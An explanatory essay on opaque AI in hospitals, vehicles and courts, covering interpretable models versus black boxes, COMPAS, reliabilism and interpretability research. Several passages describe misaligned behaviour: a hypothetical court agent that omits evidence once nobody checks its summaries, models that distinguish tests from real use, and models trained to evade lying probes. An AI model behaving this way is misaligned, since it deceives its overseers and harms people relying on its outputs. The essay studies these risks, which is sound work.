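# Opaque AI in healthcare, transport and criminal justice: hidden misalignment and public trust

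## What opacity, misalignment and trust mean in hospitals, vehicles and courts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems steer cars, help doctors read scans, and estimate for judges how likely a person is to reoffend. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that people with a stake in them cannot find out how or why they produce their outputs. Opacity affects patients, passengers and defendants, and often the doctors, drivers and judges who use the systems.

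Opacity raises two worries. The first is that a system nobody can inspect may have a lasting defect that nobody notices. The defect might be misalignment, in which the system consistently pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend. The second is that people may stop trusting the hospital, carmaker or court, as well as the software, when a defect comes to light or the institution will not explain a decision. The first problem can occur without the second, because people do not lose trust over a defect they do not know about, even if it harms them for years.

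### Where opacity comes from

Most AI in these fields uses machine learning. Developers give a program many past examples instead of writing out the rules, and the program adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the known answers. The final parameters and the procedure for applying them make up a model.

In 2016, Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or agency knows how its system works but does not disclose it. The second is lack of expertise, since people who cannot read code cannot understand a program even when it is published. The third is the size and complexity of the model, which can prevent even experts with full access from understanding it. These sources need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, but it will not help a judge who cannot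 read the disclosed code or make a network of many millions of parameters easier to understand.

Scholars disagree about how much weight each source of opacity deserves. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the debate has overstated technical opacity, because a developer can disclose a good deal about even an inscrutable model, including the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices. They concentrate on deliberate opacity, which its defenders usually justify by arguing either that the details are trade secrets or that people who knew them would "game" the system to win benefits they do not deserve.

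The computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguished two kinds of technical opacity, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) applies the distinction to medicine. A model has inference opacity when experts who examine it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It has training opacity when they cannot say how the training data produced the parameters. A doctor whose software flags a mole as malignant might want to know what in the photograph triggered the flag, which is a question about inference, or which earlier patients' data led the model to respond that way, which is a question about training.

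Inference opacity and training opacity have different causes. Inference opacity comes from size. A person can hold only a few things in short-term memory, while a diagnostic network may have millions of parameters. Size can make other models opaque too. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow with five branches but impossible to follow with a million. Training opacity arises because many learning methods are sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order in which the examples arrive, so the training of even a very small model can be impossible to trace. An interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, removes inference opacity but may not reduce training opacity.

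### Architectural transparency

Architectural transparency is how much outsiders can learn about a system's design and operation: its objective, its inputs, the type of model, the software around the model and the people who operate the system. Outsiders can learn important things this way without following the system's computations. For example, they might discover that a hospital's triage software predicts length of stay rather than danger to life.

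Developers often withhold this kind of information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI, sorts disclosure by stage: upstream (the data and decisions that precede training), the model, and downstream (how the system interacts with users and society). Training data is particularly opaque, and many companies do not even share a model's size and architecture.

The Public Safety Assessment is an interpretable model that many American courts use when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It combines nine factors, such as age and past convictions, into scores for the risk that the person will miss a court date or face a new arrest. The formula is public, and the Utah Judiciary's *Public Safety Assessment* page offers a guide to calculating the scores by hand.

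To produce a score, someone has to look up the defendant's record and enter it. A local policy called a "decision-making framework" then translates the score into advice about release and its conditions, which a judge can follow or depart from. Utah lists its frameworks county by county beside the formula. If a court published only the formula, the model would be transparent but the workflow around it would still be opaque. Defendants could compute their own scores but couldn't learn why the same score led to release in one county and strict supervision in the next.

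Transparency also depends on who receives the information. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish the people a system makes decisions about, the wider public, and commercial competitors. These groups want different information and could use it differently, so they conclude that disclosure need not be all or nothing. For example, a carmaker can open its records to a safety regulator but keep them from its rivals.

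### Misalignment and other faults

A fault is any lasting defect that makes a system give wrong outputs, and misalignment is one kind of fault. Researchers disagree about how to define misalignment, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, collects the rival definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a system misaligned if its goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Joe Carlsmith defines misalignment as unintended behaviour that stems specifically from a problem with the system's objectives. The definition based on goals is broad enough to include a system that valued people drinking green tea very slightly too much, even if it never did any harm.

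The behavioural reading is easier to use in hospitals and courts because an inspector can observe outputs. It also suits simple software such as a risk score, which has no wishes and "pursues" a target only in the sense that training adjusted its numbers until its outputs matched that target.

The definition depends on the intentions of the people responsible, who may intend something bad. If an insurer sets up a model to reject as many valid claims as possible, and the model does so, it is working as intended. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a conflict between the public and a decision-maker who is supposed to act in the public's interest. The harm can be as great as when a model doesn't work as intended, but the remedy is to change the insurer's incentives. Checking the model against its specification would reveal no fault.

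In the simplest form of misalignment, a system learns to predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Suppose a hospital wants software to identify the patients in most pain. Its records contain no measure of pain, so the developers train the software to predict the number of painkiller prescriptions instead. Patients whose doctors prescribe sparingly then get low scores, however much they suffer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

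A system trained for the correct goal can still learn a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, a carmaker might train a camera system to recognise roadworks using footage in which every crew happened to arrive in an orange truck. If the system learns to detect orange trucks instead, it will score very well on more footage from the same source, but the car will drive straight towards a crew with a white van.

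In the remaining form, an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps on its own) acquires a goal in training that testing does not reveal. Suppose a court trains an agent to summarise case files, and clerks grade the summaries. The agent might learn to aim for high grades rather than accuracy. As long as the clerks compare each summary with the file, both aims produce the same summaries and the agent passes every test. Once it is in daily use and nobody opens the files, it begins to leave out evidence that would make a summary long and awkward.

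Researchers have produced a toy version of this. In an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, they trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In the original levels, collecting the coin and reaching that spot had required the same behaviour, so the two goals could not be told apart. Some more capable models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, cautions that many of the most alarming examples of misaligned behaviour come from experiments that researchers staged to provoke it. For the narrow scoring tools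 common in hospitals and courts, bad proxies and shortcuts are a greater risk than such behaviour, though this will probably change as these institutions give agents more to do.

Outsiders need different evidence to detect each form of misalignment. A bad proxy usually appears in the design documents, so disclosing the system's objective could be enough to expose it. A shortcut is not documented, because the developers do not know about it. Finding one requires testing the model on cases from elsewhere, or some way of seeing what it responds to. If a model's goal matches the intended one in every test, detecting the difference may require either new tests in which the two goals lead to different behavior or examining the model's internal workings.

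Software errors and operator errors are different from misalignment, which is a fault in what the system pursues. A software error is a mistake in the program that carries out the design. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that inspectors found one in the Dutch probation service's risk tool, where the formulas for convicted people and for suspects had been swapped. An operator error is a mistake by the people who run the system. For example, staff might misread a field on a form and enter arrests as convictions for months. Fixing a software error makes the system do what its designers meant, but a misaligned system will still pursue the wrong thing after every line of code is corrected, and may pursue it more efficiently.

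When a system is opaque, a defendant with an inflated score cannot tell whether the cause is a poor proxy, a swapped formula or a typing mistake. A fault in an opaque system is therefore not enough to show hidden misalignment.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, describe trust as relying on others in the expectation that they will act competently and in good faith. Trust is an attitude and can be mistaken. A system or institution is trustworthy if it deserves that trust, which Sagona and colleagues say depends on competence, honesty and concern for the well-being of the person who trusts. Honesty and concern fit a hospital better than software, and doctors who trust a tool mostly expect it to be predictable.

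Reliance means acting on a tool's output, which people can do without trusting it. A defendant has no choice about the court's risk tool. A doctor who doubts a piece of software might still follow it if its advice became the accepted standard of care, because ignoring it could then bring liability for a bad outcome. This makes evidence harder to interpret, because a survey that asks people whether they trust a tool measures an attitude, while a log of how often they follow its advice measures reliance.

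Sagona and colleagues doubt that trust requires understanding. They point out that the precise mechanism of acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, remains unclear, and that people came to trust it through clinical trials, regulation and decades of use. Patients do not understand MRI machines either, but they trust the doctor who reads the scan.

That example also shows that trust has more than one object. Sagona and colleagues separate a patient's trust in an AI tool from trust in the doctor and in the health system. The same distinction applies elsewhere. A passenger can trust the driving software but not the company, and someone can trust a judge but not the score the judge is given. Spillover is the spread of distrust from one failed system to other systems or to the institution using it. How far that happens is an empirical question. More trust is not always better. If a fault is well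 hidden, people may have high confidence in a tool that does not deserve it, and discovering the fault makes their confidence lower but more accurate.

### What AI does in the three fields, and who can see inside

In medicine, AI supports diagnosis, risk prediction and decisions about surgery. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 AI devices by September 2024, according to Sagona and colleagues, and Hatherley and colleagues say clinical use is still at an early stage but has grown exponentially since 2018. Other tools record and write up consultations, and insurers use AI to set prices, process claims and look for fraud. Even the designers of a deep neural network cannot follow the reasoning behind each output. Regulators see the evidence that manufacturers submit. Hospitals see inputs, outputs and whatever documentation the vendor supplies, and the clinicians who use the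 product may have had no say in choosing it. Patients see the least, since they may never learn that an algorithm influenced their diagnosis.

The most common AI on the roads is driver assistance, software that keeps a car in its lane, holds its distance and brakes in an emergency while a human driver remains responsible. Driverless taxis also carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. In a typical design, neural networks use data from cameras and other sensors to identify the objects around the vehicle, and other software predicts how those objects will move and plans a path. Some companies also employ remote staff, whom passengers never see, to advise a vehicle when it gets stuck. The manufacturer holds the detailed logs, which regulators and crash investigators can demand, but a pedestrian knows only what the vehicle did. Over-the-air updates make crashes harder to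 investigate, because a car may be running different software a month after it crashed.

Police forces use AI to match faces and to direct patrols, and courts and probation services use it to estimate risk. Access to information about how these tools work varies greatly, even between tools that do the same job. A presentation on the website of the New Mexico Legislature contrasts the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors, with COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a secret formula to combine answers from a 137-item questionnaire and interview. The Dutch probation service has used a risk algorithm called OxRec in some 44,000 cases a year, and the government's Algorithm Register has a public entry for it. According to the entry, developers built OxRec on Swedish data, researchers then checked it on Dutch data, and its results go into an appendix to the advice that probation officers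 write. The probation service decided to pause OxRec after a critical inspection, as a February memo from the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2026) records.

The people most exposed to the risks of an AI system are rarely those who can best see how it works. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

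### Four questions for every case

Documented failures in these fields differ so much that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each: what the fault was, what hid it, how long it lasted, who found it, and how.

The answer to the first question should say whether the system was pursuing the wrong goal, the program was defective, or the people running it were at fault, though sometimes there is not enough evidence to tell. To explain what hid the fault, one has to ask whether disclosure, or a model that people could follow, would have revealed it sooner. Showing that the system was opaque is not enough, because some faults persist in plain view when nobody checks. Duration, the time from the start of the fault to its discovery, is a rough measure of how well an institution monitors its own tools. This measure is biased because every documented fault was eventually found,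 so the best-hidden ones are missing from the record.

How people discover a hidden misalignment matters most for deciding what to do about opacity. Validation means measuring a system's performance on cases it was not built from, ideally in the place where it will operate. Post-market surveillance is the systematic checking of a product's performance after it has gone into use. Neither requires anyone to understand the model, but other methods try to explain its outputs or internal workings. A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the result. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what a neural network's internal computations do. Sometimes the discovery starts with a person affected by a decision. That depends on contestability,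 which is the person's ability to obtain reasons for the decision and have it reviewed. Contestability is of little use to people who do not know that an algorithm was involved.

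## The view that opaque models should not make high-stakes decisions

One response to hidden faults is to keep opaque models away from any decision that could harm someone's health or take away their liberty. Two groups of researchers defend this response, for different kinds of model. Computer scientists who build risk scores for courts and hospitals argue that opaque models are usually unnecessary there, because a model that people can understand would be just as accurate. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, mostly study large neural networks that nobody knows how to replace with anything simpler. They argue that a good test record is not enough reason to trust such a network, and that someone also has to examine how it works internally.

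### Why explanations of black boxes go wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. She objects to the common practice of building a black box and adding a post hoc explanation, which is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

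She argues that such an explanation must be wrong about the original model in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, a hospital could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong about the model for the other 10%, and a doctor has no way of knowing which group the next patient is in.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but be wrong about how the model produced them. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history, not race. Both correlate with race in American data, so a second model built to explain the first could imitate its predictions fairly well by using race. Race would then wrongly appear to be the reason for a defendant's score. Rudin thinks journalists made a mistake of this kind in the dispute over racial bias in COMPAS, the commercial risk tool with the secret formula. Saliency maps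 highlight parts of an image but do not show what the network does with them. Rudin prints two maps for a single photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look almost identical.

Post hoc methods are still useful. Rudin would keep many of them under a more modest name, such as "summaries of predictions", because they show how outputs vary with inputs. A summary that is right nine times in ten can teach an engineer a lot when looking for shortcuts a model has learned, but a judge setting bail needs the reason in one particular case.

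Opacity also causes practical problems. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Its long questionnaire makes typing errors likely. She calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. (With 130 entries and independent mistakes, the figure is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.) A defendant who cannot see how the entries combine has little hope of showing that a typing error affected the score.

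### Why a simple model is probably available

Hospitals and courts might accept these drawbacks if black boxes were more accurate than interpretable models. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as age, blood pressure or number of past arrests.

Her theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains the most accurate model that any method can produce from a dataset and every other model that comes close, say within one percentage point. Finite data are not enough to determine which of these models is best, and the set may be very large. Its members can have nearly the same overall accuracy and still disagree about individual people. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains some functions that a much simpler function could approximate closely. That simpler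 function would be nearly as accurate, so it would also belong to the set.

Rudin suspects that datasets often have a large Rashomon set and that a large set often includes a simple model, but neither is guaranteed. Her evidence is that very different methods, such as neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees), tend to perform about equally well on the same data. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be a hard computational problem. But anyone can test the claim on a particular dataset by trying to build one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try. The field developed on low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online adverts, where a wrong answer does little harm and nobody has much reason to ask for a readable model.

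Some researchers who tried using interpretable models succeeded. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. She reports that it won a prize and that the black boxes were no more accurate. Earlier she had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. When the data was held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from using the models' results to find and correct errors in the data and then retraining, which is much harder with an opaque model.

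### The rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
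4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule does not apply to a woman of 23 with two prior offences, but the second does, so the model predicts arrest. On her 24th birthday the prediction changes, though her record is the same. The model also predicts arrest for a man of 19 with no record, but not for a woman of 19 with no record. People may well object to these predictions, but they can at least see the rules that produce them, and a legislature that thought sex should not count could have that rule removed and the model rebuilt.

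An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, though a probation officer might have written one like it. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules, where λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so the algorithm uses theorems to discard most of them unexamined. It finds the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

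Rudin reports that the rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and of true and false negatives on those data. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, tested a simple linear classifier that used only two facts about each Broward County defendant, age and number of past convictions. It predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which has 137 items, and both were right about roughly two defendants in three.

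These results undermine the case for buying COMPAS. They are weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because COMPAS is opaque only because it is secret. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand, without machine learning, and that, judging by its documentation, people could follow it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy. On the separate question of whether complexity does, Rudin cites other studies that compared standard machine-learning methods with interpretable ones for several crime types and several definitions of reoffending. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate in those studies too.

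A court that switched from COMPAS to the equally accurate rule list would still be wrong about a third of the people it scored. It would also still be predicting arrest, which is a proxy for crime and depends partly on where the police patrol. An interpretable model shows its inputs and rules, but someone still has to ask whether it predicts the right outcome.

The same research group builds point scores, which give a judge more than a yes or no. One adds a point if the person is 18 to 24 on release, subtracts one if they are 40 or over, and adds points for various kinds of prior arrest. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. A judge who knows something the score leaves out, such as an unusually serious charge, can see how much a point changes the risk and adjust the estimate.

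Rudin proposes a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A milder version would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods were at the same task. Either rule would make sellers look for an interpretable model. At present they have a financial reason not to, since it is difficult to charge for a model simple enough to fit on an index card.

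### A separate argument from medical care

Rudin's argument would be much weaker if a black box turned out to be far more accurate than any readable model. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, the philosopher Chan (2023) makes an argument that would still hold, which is that doctors owe patients an explanation of their diagnosis and treatment even if the software is reliable. A patient who understands an upsetting diagnosis is less likely to deny it, and one who knows the reason for a treatment is more likely to persist through its side effects. Patients also need reasons in order to choose between treatments according to their own priorities, since they may give length of life less weight than the software does.

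Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use a black box the way a writer uses a spellchecker, accepting its suggestions only after confirming them independently. A doctor may also use one when a patient's condition is so dire that the possible benefit clearly outweighs the loss. The spellchecker exception allows wide use where doctors can verify a suggested answer. But it excludes the cases in which software would add most, where it detects something that no doctor can confirm. Chan accepts that this gives up some of AI's power.

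### Images and language

The main objection to Rudin's position is that her best examples all use tabular data. A medical scan consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone, and no known short list of rules works as well as a deep network for interpreting one. Images from a driverless car's cameras pose the same problem.

Rudin replies that a network can be interpretable in a looser sense. Her colleagues added a "prototype layer" to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer picks out parts of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Because the network bases its decision on these comparisons, they are not a post hoc explanation.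 Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the original black boxes.

This is a partial answer. A radiologist using such a system could see that it had matched a shadow on the new scan to a shadow on an old one, and could disagree. But the layers underneath are still an ordinary deep network, and they determine what counts as similar. If the network matched two shadows because both scans came from the same machine, the display might still look reasonable.

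The objection is stronger for language tasks. No simple model can summarise a case file or write up a consultation as well as a large language model. Rudin's proposed rule would not forbid the language model, since it applies only where an equally good interpretable alternative exists. A court could still restrict the model's role. For example, it could use the model to pull past convictions out of a file, have a clerk check them against the record, and use a point score to estimate the risk. This keeps the decision readable, but it helps only where the decision depends on a few facts that someone can check.

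### The alignment argument for looking inside

Alignment researchers start from systems like these, for which a simple substitute is not on offer. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, surveys their work. Developers usually align a language model by having people rate its answers and training it to produce answers that people rate highly. Naseem's complaint is that this treats the model as a black box, and gives little insight into whether the model has taken on the values its trainers wanted or only learned to imitate them. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

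1. Tests show how a model behaves in a limited number of situations, and models that pursue different things can behave identically in all of them.
2. Some of those models would do harm in situations that the tests left out, or once they could tell that the testing was over.
3. Before giving a model a high-stakes job, the people responsible need good grounds for believing that it is not one of the harmful ones.
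4. What a model pursues depends on its internal computations, so examining them can separate models that tests cannot.
5. Therefore the people responsible need evidence about the model's internals as well as its test results.

The first premise is close to Rudin's point about the Rashomon set, which is that many different models fit the same data. Rudin finds this encouraging because one of those models is probably simple, but alignment researchers worry because training picks one of them and the data aren't enough to tell which. Naseem cites some evidence that the worry is realistic. Researchers compared the internals of language models before and after training on human ratings, and found that the training mostly changed the parts that govern the opening and style of an answer. The parts that handle knowledge and reasoning stayed largely the same, which suggests that the training works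 more like a filter on behaviour than a change in values.

The second premise matters more for some systems than for others. A tool that scores X-rays cannot tell that it is being tested, and a hospital can look for shortcuts by testing the tool on its own patients, without examining the model's internal workings. The argument is stronger for an agent that can recognise a test, because more tests of the same sort might not help.

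Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. Naseem reports evidence that the reasons language models give can be superficial or misleading. Rudin's complaint about post hoc explanations also applies to these explanations, even though the model writes them itself.

Most critics dispute the fourth premise because internal evidence is still partial. A common technique is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect whether a network's internal activity contains some piece of information, such as whether the statement it is producing is false. A probe can show that the information is present without showing that the network uses it. Activation patching gives better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers run the network on a corrupted input, restore the original activity in one component at a time, and see which restorations bring back the original output. This takes a great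 deal of computation, and the number of combinations to try grows rapidly with the size of the network. Networks also seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, so a single neuron rarely has one meaning. Naseem says that probes for lying are reasonably accurate but become less reliable when the deception is sophisticated or when the model's training has taught it to evade them.

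Defenders reply that internal evidence only has to add something to the tests, and that researchers can combine methods to offset some of their weaknesses. They might use one technique to find where a network represents a concept, then use patching to check whether that representation affects the output. This reply is more convincing when inspectors find a problem than when they find nothing. If they find a component that makes a court's summarising agent drop awkward evidence, that is a strong reason not to use the agent, even if their tools are incomplete. If they find nothing, the agent may be sound or the tools may have missed a problem, and researchers have only begun experiments to measure how often each happens.

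Anyone who accepts the whole argument must conclude that, if present tools cannot supply the grounds required by the third premise, nobody should yet give such models high-stakes jobs. Inspecting the models as well as possible before deploying them would not be enough. An institution that already uses them would have to lower the standard of proof or limit what the models may decide.

### What experts think of the link

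The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues covered both opacity and misalignment. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between, so they can reconsider without deferring to the most senior. It ran from September to November 2025 with 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Participants rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise. More of them claimed expertise in "lack of transparency or interpretability" (163) than in any other risk, and 125 claimed it in AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

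For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the research group, MIT FutureTech, told them to go by the most severe. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

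Lack of transparency did not rank among the five most severe risks, or among the five that experts most often chose as their greatest worry. The panel's average estimate of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe was between 5% and 10% with precautions in place. For misalignment, the average estimate was 9% with precautions and about 17% without. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

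The survey did not ask whether opacity hides misalignment, but some experts discussed the link in their written comments. One listed misalignment and lack of transparency among the top three concerns and called them "strictly connected", because people who cannot interpret a model cannot know whether it is lying. The expert added that models are often right for the wrong reasons, which makes them fragile in unfamiliar cases. Another expert saw no meaningful risk to society in opacity itself and thought other items on the list better captured its bad effects. A third blamed black boxes for crashes of Boeing aircraft, but the flight-control software in those crashes was conventional code, which is a reason to treat the comments with some caution.

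The first two experts both treat opacity as a condition that allows other things to go wrong, but they differ over whether to count it separately. If many of the panel reasoned like the second expert, they would have counted the harm resulting from opacity under misalignment, so the modest rating for opacity is compatible with a strong link between the two. Saeri and colleagues published excerpts from the comments but did not report how many experts held each view.

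## The view that tested results matter more than explanations

Other researchers think institutions should judge a system by its results: how often it is right about the kind of people it will assess, and whether it does better than the doctors or officials who would otherwise decide. If an opaque system makes fewer mistakes, rejecting it harms people such as the patients whose illness it would have caught. These researchers write mostly about medicine, where doctors have long relied on things they could not explain.

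### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence that patients got better. A randomised trial, which assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, can provide such evidence without any theory of how the treatment works.

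Doctors have also relied on theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. That reasoning was easy to follow, but trials showed it was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of those people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though their developers had reasons to expect them to work.

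Defenders of opaque medical software conclude that a good trial is stronger evidence than a good explanation. They add that doctors' judgement is often opaque too. If a drug was tested on healthier people, for example, a doctor deciding whether it will suit an 80-year-old with kidney disease relies on experience that colleagues cannot inspect and might not share. A hospital can check software more easily, by running it on thousands of past cases and measuring how often it is wrong.

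This argument supports a hospital using a model only for the task on which it has been tested, just as regulators approve a drug only for particular conditions. For example, a model might accurately predict which heart patients will die within a month under ordinary care. That record does not show who could safely go without that care, because the predictions reflect the treatment that patients received.

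The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital and from year to year, but a model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, when its patients differ from those in the trial, or when the manufacturer updates the software.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) set out a theory they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor has good reason to believe an output if the system that produced it gives correct results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary black box, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, the medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives for the next patient is right, even though they cannot retrace the calculation.

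The staff still need evidence that dose-AI is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four sources of it. Developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can run a robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice in how they built the model. They can also look at the record of earlier successes and failures, and ask experts to judge the results. This evidence does not automatically apply in a new place. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

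Durán and Jongsma also doubt that post hoc explanations solve the problem. Someone has to show that the program producing the explanation describes the black box correctly, and that program may be just as hard to inspect. This objection does not apply to Rudin's rule list for predicting rearrest, which needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma say little against such models beyond asking whether building them would defeat the purpose of using AI. They would even count transparency as one more sign of reliability.

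Being justified in believing a result is different from being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first, so the algorithm's reliability is not enough to decide what to do.

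This distinction provides an answer to Chan, who argued that doctors owe patients an explanation even when the software is reliable. Durán and Jongsma reply that patients need to understand the possible treatments, their risks and how each fits their own priorities, and that a doctor can discuss all of this without explaining the algorithm. They propose that the software list several suitable treatments instead of one. That protects the patient's choice of treatment, but a patient who asks why the software diagnosed cancer will still get no answer beyond its track record.

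### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent people are. An official who grants bail or a loan relies partly on hunches and first impressions, and may not know it. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Nobody expects a judge's reasons for a decision to describe the mental processes that led to it.

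Short reasons of this kind are usually enough. Someone who spends months deciding whether to buy a house will probably explain the decision in a few sentences, naming the one factor that mattered most. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions are explained in the same way, and that more technical detail can make them harder to understand. They support a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they want it to refer to beliefs and aims, as people's explanations to each other do. They object to demands for an account of the software's internal workings.

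Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

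The second premise is easier to doubt. A judge with an odd prejudice affects the defendants in one courtroom, while a risk tool with the same prejudice affects defendants in every court that uses it. A stricter standard for the tool could be reasonable even if the judge's mind is no easier to inspect. Stated reasons are also useful even when they did not cause the decision, because an appeal court can check them against the evidence and the law. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this, since they want algorithms to provide reasons that people can review.

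Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks experts are a better comparison for opaque AI than ordinary people are. A patient would need something like a medical degree to follow a specialist's reasoning fully, yet can reasonably defer to the specialist. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, so opaque AI may be acceptable where they can establish its trustworthiness in other ways. However, other experts can follow an expert's reasoning and object to it, as when a second cardiologist finds the flaw in a colleague's diagnosis. They cannot do this with a deep network that nobody understands.

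### What refusal would cost

How much this matters depends on how well opaque systems perform. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors working on a case together.

An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test. Microsoft's researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and divided each one into steps. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. The doctor or AI system being assessed chooses which questions to ask and which medical tests to run, and names a diagnosis when ready. This is closer to a real consultation than a multiple-choice exam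 is, because in an exam the examiner has already selected the relevant facts.

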